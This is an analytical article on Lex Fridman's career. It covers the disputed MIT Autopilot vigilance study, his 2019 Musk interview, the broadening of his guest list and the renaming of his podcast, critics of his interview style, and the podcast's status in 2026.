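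Another problem is that the researchers looked for tricky situations at disengagements, so they mainly saw cases in which the driver had already taken over. If a driver was looking at a phone and Autopilot happened to cope, there was no disengagement to label. The recordings also contained no crashes. The data are good evidence that these owners usually chose sensible moments to take over, but not of how often drivers should have taken over and didn't, or of whether Autopilot makes driving safer.

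Niedermeyer also thought the researchers had neglected the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a lorry while Autopilot was on. The National Transportation Safety Board had investigated the crash and criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and for not checking their attention properly. Fridman's team had suggested that drivers learned Autopilot's limits by being free to try it in many places. Musk had said that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent. If both are right, experience teaches drivers where Autopilot fails but also makes them less worried about it.

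Peer review might have forced the researchers to address some of these points before the public saw the result. Niedermeyer doubted that either the Autopilot paper or the wider project would pass peer review. Later in 2019, the journal IEEE Access published the paper describing the wider project, so he was wrong about at least that part. But that paper explains how the team collected its data and does not establish the Autopilot finding.

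Niedermeyer had given Fridman no space to respond in the article but offered to publish a reply. Autonocast, a podcast Niedermeyer co-hosted, returned to the controversy on 18 April in the episode *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*. By then Fridman had addressed some of the doubts in his interview with Musk.

### The interview with Musk

At the start of his podcast interview with Elon Musk, Fridman explained that Tesla's team had approached him after the paper came out. He had agreed to the interview on the condition that he controlled the questions and what he released, and said he had cut "nothing of substance". He had never spoken to Musk before, owned a Tesla or held shares in the company, and Tesla had never funded his research. He also reminded listeners that a podcast "is not a scientific paper".

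Much of the conversation was about engineering. Musk said Tesla had about 400,000 cars on the road with a full set of sensors, and estimated that this gave it 99 per cent of all such data. When a driver took over, Tesla tried to work out whether Autopilot had made a mistake or the driver had simply wanted to do something else. Musk, whose rule was that "all input is error", wanted to improve the car, while Fridman's team had sorted disengagements in much the same way to study the driver.

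Fridman then described his study and asked whether the result would hold for Tesla drivers in general. He called his sample "just a small subset" and suggested that a minority of drivers might become less attentive. Musk did not say whether he thought they would. He expected the question to become irrelevant because Autopilot was improving so fast. He predicted that human intervention would make the car less safe by the following year at the latest, and said he would be "shocked" if it did not. He compared drivers to lift operators, whom people would no longer trust to work the lever. In 2021 Electrek was still reminding owners that they were responsible for the car while Autopilot was on.

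Musk's answer concerned a car that no longer needs a driver, but the danger Fridman's team had described arises while the car still needs one. If Autopilot meets a situation it can't handle every 20 miles, and an alert driver misses one in 10,000 of these, there is a failure every 200,000 miles. If an improved version needs help only every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver misses one case in ten, there is a failure every 100,000 miles. Failures are then twice as frequent, even though the car needs help 500 times less often. Fridman did not press Musk on this, though he asked about a remedy, cameras that watch the driver.

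Musk thought driver monitoring made sense only while a car was no more reliable than a person. Fridman said in his recorded introduction that he disagreed and expected cameras to help in both the short and the long term. He let Musk state his view in the interview but put much of his own objection in the introduction, where Musk could not respond.

Near the end they discussed AGI. Musk repeated his distinction between narrow and general AI, comparing it to that between a toaster and a computer. He thought a few key ideas were still missing but that AGI would arrive "very quickly", and that people would then have to decide what to do "if we even have that choice". Fridman moved on to whether people could love an AI system. Musk replied that if no test could distinguish its love from the real thing, there was no difference. Fridman had said something similar about consciousness to Tegmark a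 year earlier.

### The larger audience

In *The Idiot* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), Maddy Crowell called the study and the interview Fridman's "real break". She wrote that the interview raised his viewership from the thousands into the millions and gave him access to Silicon Valley. In an April 2023 profile of Fridman, Business Insider had also reported a large rise in viewing after the interview.

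The timing makes it plausible that Musk's appearance caused much of the growth, but does not prove it. CJR gave no dated viewing figures from 2019, and one very popular episode can raise a channel's total views without bringing viewers back for the next. Better evidence would be a comparison of views for the episodes just before and after Musk's, each counted the same length of time after release. Fridman's appearances on Joe Rogan's much larger podcast may also have brought in listeners. Musk was not his first prominent guest, either. Eric Schmidt had appeared in 2018, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman appeared on 3 April 2019, nine days before Musk.

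The study's link to the interview is easier to show, because Musk had quoted the abstract and Tesla then contacted Fridman. Musk also presented the result with more certainty than the researchers did. In their summary on MIT's website, which a Tesla owner copied into a forum thread called *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*, they wrote only that drivers in this dataset "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance".

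The study later disappeared from MIT's website. Fridman left AgeLab after the study's release and took an unpaid position in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The timing alone does not show that the criticism caused either change. By 2022 he was a research scientist at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, whose director, Sertac Karaman, had been a guest speaker in the first driving course. MIT's press office told CJR in 2025 that Fridman still worked there.

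## The wider guest list and the change of name, 2019 to 2026

Fridman began to look beyond AI for guests before the Musk interview enlarged his audience. On 20 March 2019, three weeks before Musk's episode, he released "Revolutionary Ideas in Science, Math, and Society", a conversation with the mathematician Eric Weinstein, who managed the investment firm Thiel Capital. Earlier guests from outside AI had either worked in software or come to talk about minds and machines. Fridman introduced Weinstein as the founder of the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of public intellectuals that included Steven Pinker and Joe Rogan.

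### From string theory to Stalin

Physicists came next, with Sean Carroll in July 2019 and Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory, on 26 September. Susskind was still an unusual choice, since six of the nine interviews just before his on Fridman's website were with people who researched AI or built robots. About three minutes of his 58-minute episode were on machine learning, according to its outline.

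Two guests in December worked in fields further from AI, but Fridman still found a link to it. Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, appeared on 2 December. According to the outline in My Podcast Data, about 12 minutes covered Dalio's principles for using AI, and most of the rest covered management, money and the economy. Three days later, the guest was Whitney Cummings, a stand-up comedian whose latest Netflix special featured a robot built to look like her. She and Fridman talked about robots for roughly the first 20 minutes, then about surveillance, animals, neurology and love.

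Stephen Kotkin, a Princeton historian who was writing a three-volume work on Stalin, appeared on 3 January 2020. The outline of his 98-minute interview covers Stalin's rise, Putin, corruption in Russia and the ideal political system. No heading mentions AI or any other technology. Fridman still described the conversation as "part of the Artificial Intelligence podcast", a name he kept for nearly eight more months.

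The pandemic gave him another reason to invite guests from other fields. In April 2020 he interviewed Dmitry Korkin, a computational biologist whose group had used the coronavirus's genome to reconstruct the shapes of its main proteins. The same month Weinstein returned for a conversation of nearly three hours, which started with the pandemic and ended with Weinstein's theory of physics, MIT, Harvard and his legacy.

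Episodes had also become much longer. They averaged about an hour in 2018, but the 22 that My Podcast Data lists between 7 March and 22 June 2020 average about 109 minutes. The longest of these, with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, lasts more than four hours.

### The first regular sponsor

Until November 2019, Fridman had asked listeners for good ratings and for donations through the website Patreon. On 19 November another podcast, Pessimists Archive, sponsored a single episode. Three days later, Cash App, a mobile payment service, became the first regular sponsor. New users who entered Fridman's code received $10, and another $10 went to FIRST, a non-profit that teaches young people through robotics. Cash App sponsored every episode until mid-March 2020, and by August a typical episode had three sponsors.

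The sponsors gave the podcast an income that did not depend on MIT, in the same year that Fridman moved to an unpaid position there. They also created a possible conflict of interest when he interviewed Jack Dorsey in April 2020, because Dorsey headed Square, which owned Cash App. The episode's description names only MasterClass, which sells online courses, as a sponsor.

### The announcement of 24 August 2020

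Fridman announced the new name in a short Lex Fridman Podcast video, *Now in ASCII + Name Change*. He presented it as "version 2.0" of the podcast, with a new name and video shown in ASCII, as pictures made of keyboard characters. He said he "may or may not be kidding" about the ASCII.

He gave three reasons for the name. Most people already called it the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had also been interviewing physicists, historians, philosophers, mathematicians, writers and athletes, and a name without "AI" in it would give him more freedom to do so. He still wanted to talk to leading researchers in AI, science and technology, and also to people from other fields who had influenced his life.

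His third reason was that guests who worked even slightly outside AI, in subjects such as neuroscience, physics, chemistry and mathematics, had been "intimidated by the name AI". It was easier to invite them to a show with what he called a "silly generic name", his own.

The episodes he had already released support most of his second reason. None featured an athlete, unless he counted the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but he may have been thinking of interviews he had not yet published. The first martial artist appeared about a month after the announcement.

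On his website, Fridman added that "AI is still my passion" and that everything else would stay the same. He had already dropped the line that called each conversation part of the Artificial Intelligence podcast. In the descriptions of the two interviews before the announcement, the link to the show's home page also ends in "podcast" instead of "ai", though he may have edited them later.

### Guests before and after the new name

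The table below is a rough count based on Karpathy's collection of transcripts, which lists nearly every early episode by number and title. It compares the 12 episodes of 2018 with the last 40 he lists before the announcement (numbers 78 to 118; 100 is missing) and the first 40 after it (numbers 119 to 158). Each episode counts once, including those with returning guests, under the guest's main work at the time, whatever the conversation was about. AI includes robotics and self-driving cars.

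| Guest's main field | 12 episodes of 2018 | 40 before the new name | 40 after the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Other software, computing and technology companies | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Other science, mathematics and engineering | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 7 | 13 |

AI researchers and engineers made up half of the guests in 2018, about a third in the months before the announcement of the new name, and a fifth after it. Their share fell more before the announcement than after it, although 12 episodes is a small sample.

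Several cases are debatable. The count before the announcement includes Daphne Koller, who applied machine learning to medicine; Kate Darling, who studied how people relate to robots; and Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind. It leaves out Dawn Song, who worked on the security of machine learning, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on superintelligent machines. Different choices could change the figure of 13 to anything from 10 to 15.

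After the announcement, the AI group includes Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a company that made an AI companion, and Dan Kokotov, who worked on speech recognition. It leaves out Max Tegmark, who came back to discuss AI and physics, and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studied AI. Depending on how such doubtful cases are classified, this period has 6 to 10 AI guests. If every doubtful case were classified against the trend, each period would have ten AI guests and the number would not have fallen.

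The growth in the last row is harder to explain away, because the count still rises from 6 to 12 without Bostrom and Brynjolfsson. The newcomers included Rogan, the comedian Tim Dillon, the history podcaster Dan Carlin, the wrestler Dan Gable and a former fighter pilot who talked about UFOs.

These numbers fit Fridman's wish for more freedom better than his concern about intimidated guests. The scientists and mathematicians he had named as reluctant barely became more common. Appearances in that row rose from 13 before the announcement to 15 after it, but the number of different people fell from 13 to 12, because the MIT biologist Manolis Kellis came three times and Lisa Feldman Barrett twice. But the list shows only who appeared. Some of the guests may have accepted more readily under the new name, and nobody outside the show knows how many had previously declined.

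### AI under the new name

François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, appeared within a week of the announcement as the second guest under the new name. He and Fridman discussed how to define and measure intelligence. They spent 23 minutes on the ARC challenge, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

Fridman also discussed AI with guests from other fields, so counting guests by field understates how much the show covered it. In the nine interviews from 112 to 120, only three guests worked mainly on AI or robotics. Yet Fridman discussed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that summer, with four of the nine, including the neuroscientist David Eagleman and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson. He talked about AGI with Ian Hutchinson, a nuclear engineer, and spent 14 minutes on AI and mortality with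 Sheldon Solomon, a psychologist who studies the fear of death. The outlines of all nine episodes also include the meaning of life.

Fridman also kept returning to AI risk. In the late 2020 episode *Michael Littman*, he asked Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, for an opinion that others might dispute. Littman replied that he was "not particularly moved" by the idea that people might accidentally create a superintelligence that destroys human life. Fridman said, "Let's get you in trouble", and asked him to go on.

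The balance shifted from month to month. Of the 25 episodes from number 168 to number 192, in 2021, seven were about cryptocurrency and only one was with an AI researcher, Risto Miikkulainen. Later that year, four of the eight guests from number 215 to number 222 worked on AI or robotics, including Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Douglas Lenat, who had spent decades trying to give computers common sense by writing it down as explicit rules.

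### Fewer lectures

As the podcast grew, Fridman published fewer lectures. MIT's selection has 7 recordings from 2017, 17 from 2018, 7 from 2019 and 4 from 2020. Fridman gave 5 of the lectures in 2017, 6 in 2018, 4 in 2019 and 1 in 2020, a survey of recent progress in deep learning. The podcast went from 12 episodes in 2018 to 50 in 2019, and added another 56 before he changed its name.

MIT's list has nothing after 2020, but Fridman may have continued teaching. The page is only a selection, and he told listeners in the Littman episode that he would give "a few lectures on machine learning at MIT this January". He may have given those lectures without recording them, or the list may be out of date.

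Several course speakers came back as podcast guests. In the spring of 2020 Fridman interviewed Stephen Wolfram for more than three hours, then Ilya Sutskever, then Sertac Karaman, who had spoken in the first driving course. He interviewed Barrett that autumn, Ray Kurzweil in 2022 and Marc Raibert in 2024. Josh Tenenbaum, Nate Derbinsky and Richard Moyes are not guests in any of the first 277 episodes in Karpathy's list.

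On the podcast, these speakers could discuss subjects that they would probably have left out of a lecture. Sutskever's 2018 talk was about meta-learning and self-play. In his interview he also discussed whether AI developers should release powerful systems in stages, how to build an AGI and what he would ask it. At least one guest, Vladimir Vapnik, was interviewed before he lectured. He was first on the podcast in 2018, and in 2020 he gave a lecture for MIT's series and returned for a second interview.

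### The dispute over the interviews

As Fridman widened his guest list, he interviewed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2024. The wider guest list also drew criticism that his interviews with computer scientists had mostly not received. In 2023 Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge called him a "softball interviewer" with a following among the technology elite. The next year Ellen Huet of Bloomberg wrote that technology executives saw the podcast as a friendlier alternative to interviews with journalists.

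Other critics criticized particular episodes. Ben Samuels argued in Haaretz that Fridman had failed to challenge Netanyahu's claims. Helen Lewis, in *Trump's Red-Pill Podcast Tour* (The Atlantic, 2024), wrote that he let Trump make false claims about an incident at Arlington National Cemetery but spoke up to defend Rogan. She also objected that he interviewed personal friends, such as Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner, without "even a thin veneer of journalistic detachment".

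Nathan J. Robinson was more sympathetic in *The Guy Who Just Loves Everyone* (Current Affairs, 2023). He did not think Fridman was an ideologue, and believed Fridman sincerely wanted to understand people on the left and had interviewed several of them. But Robinson counted far more guests from the right-leaning "intellectual dark web", and thought that a neutral host let falsehoods go unchallenged.

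Scientists disagreed about Fridman. The computational biologist Lior Pachter told Business Insider that some academics feared he was adding to a "cacophony of misinformation". In The Boston Globe, however, Kellis praised him as a listener who is there to learn and does not try to seem smart. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at MIT, said Fridman helps people understand science and works at a higher intellectual level than many journalists. Kellis and Wilczek had both been guests, Kellis at least four times, so they knew the interviews at first hand but had also benefited from them.

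When he announced the new name, Fridman said he wanted to make the guest "the star of the show" and to ask the simplest possible questions, even if they made him look like an idiot. In the Littman episode, he said that a large team and constant commercial breaks, as on American public radio, destroy the chance of a nuanced conversation, and that he liked podcasting because there was no team. He later hired a team, and by episode 475 descriptions on his website invited people to join it.

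Simple questions suit a scientist explaining work that other experts have already checked, but they are a poor way to test a politician's account of a disputed event, because the politician has a strong reason to slant it and most listeners can't check it while they listen. A host who wants to interview politicians this way has to learn the facts beforehand and be willing to interrupt.

Fridman's restraint is partly a choice, though, since he knew a great deal about driver attention and still did not press Musk on it. That restraint probably helps him get guests who would refuse a harder interview. Listeners hear those guests at length but have to look elsewhere for objections to what they say.

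### The podcast in 2026

By late May 2026 the podcast had reached 497 episodes and more than 1,100 hours, according to Play Podcasts' *Lex Fridman Podcast*. That makes the average episode over two hours long. Fridman was releasing episodes much less often than in 2021, when he released 104, or two a week. Episode 497 was the eighth of 2026. Going by the numbering, he had released 14 by 26 October, about one every three weeks.

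The audience kept growing. The Boston Globe reported 3.6 million subscribers in early 2024. Summify gave 5.1 million for the YouTube channel in June 2026, though another count that year was slightly below 5 million.

AI is now one subject among many. The description in Radoxo's *Lex Fridman Podcast* lists 23 subjects, with technology first, AI ninth and "the human condition" last. The podcast's website still has a category called "ai", which includes an interview with the writer Douglas Murray about Putin, Trump, Israel and Gaza. The label seems left over from the podcast's old name.

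Even so, Fridman continued to interview leading figures in AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, returned for episode 475. In episode 490, the researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka surveyed the state of AI in 2026, including language models, programming, China and AGI.

Episode 496 was about video software. According to Podrocket's *Lex Fridman Podcast*, one of its guests was Jean-Baptiste Kempf, the lead developer of VLC. VLC's ASCII mode had delighted Fridman when he announced the podcast's new name. The particle physicist Don Lincoln followed on 29 May with an episode on antimatter and dark energy. On 26 October, episode 503 returned to AI and covered its use in mathematics.
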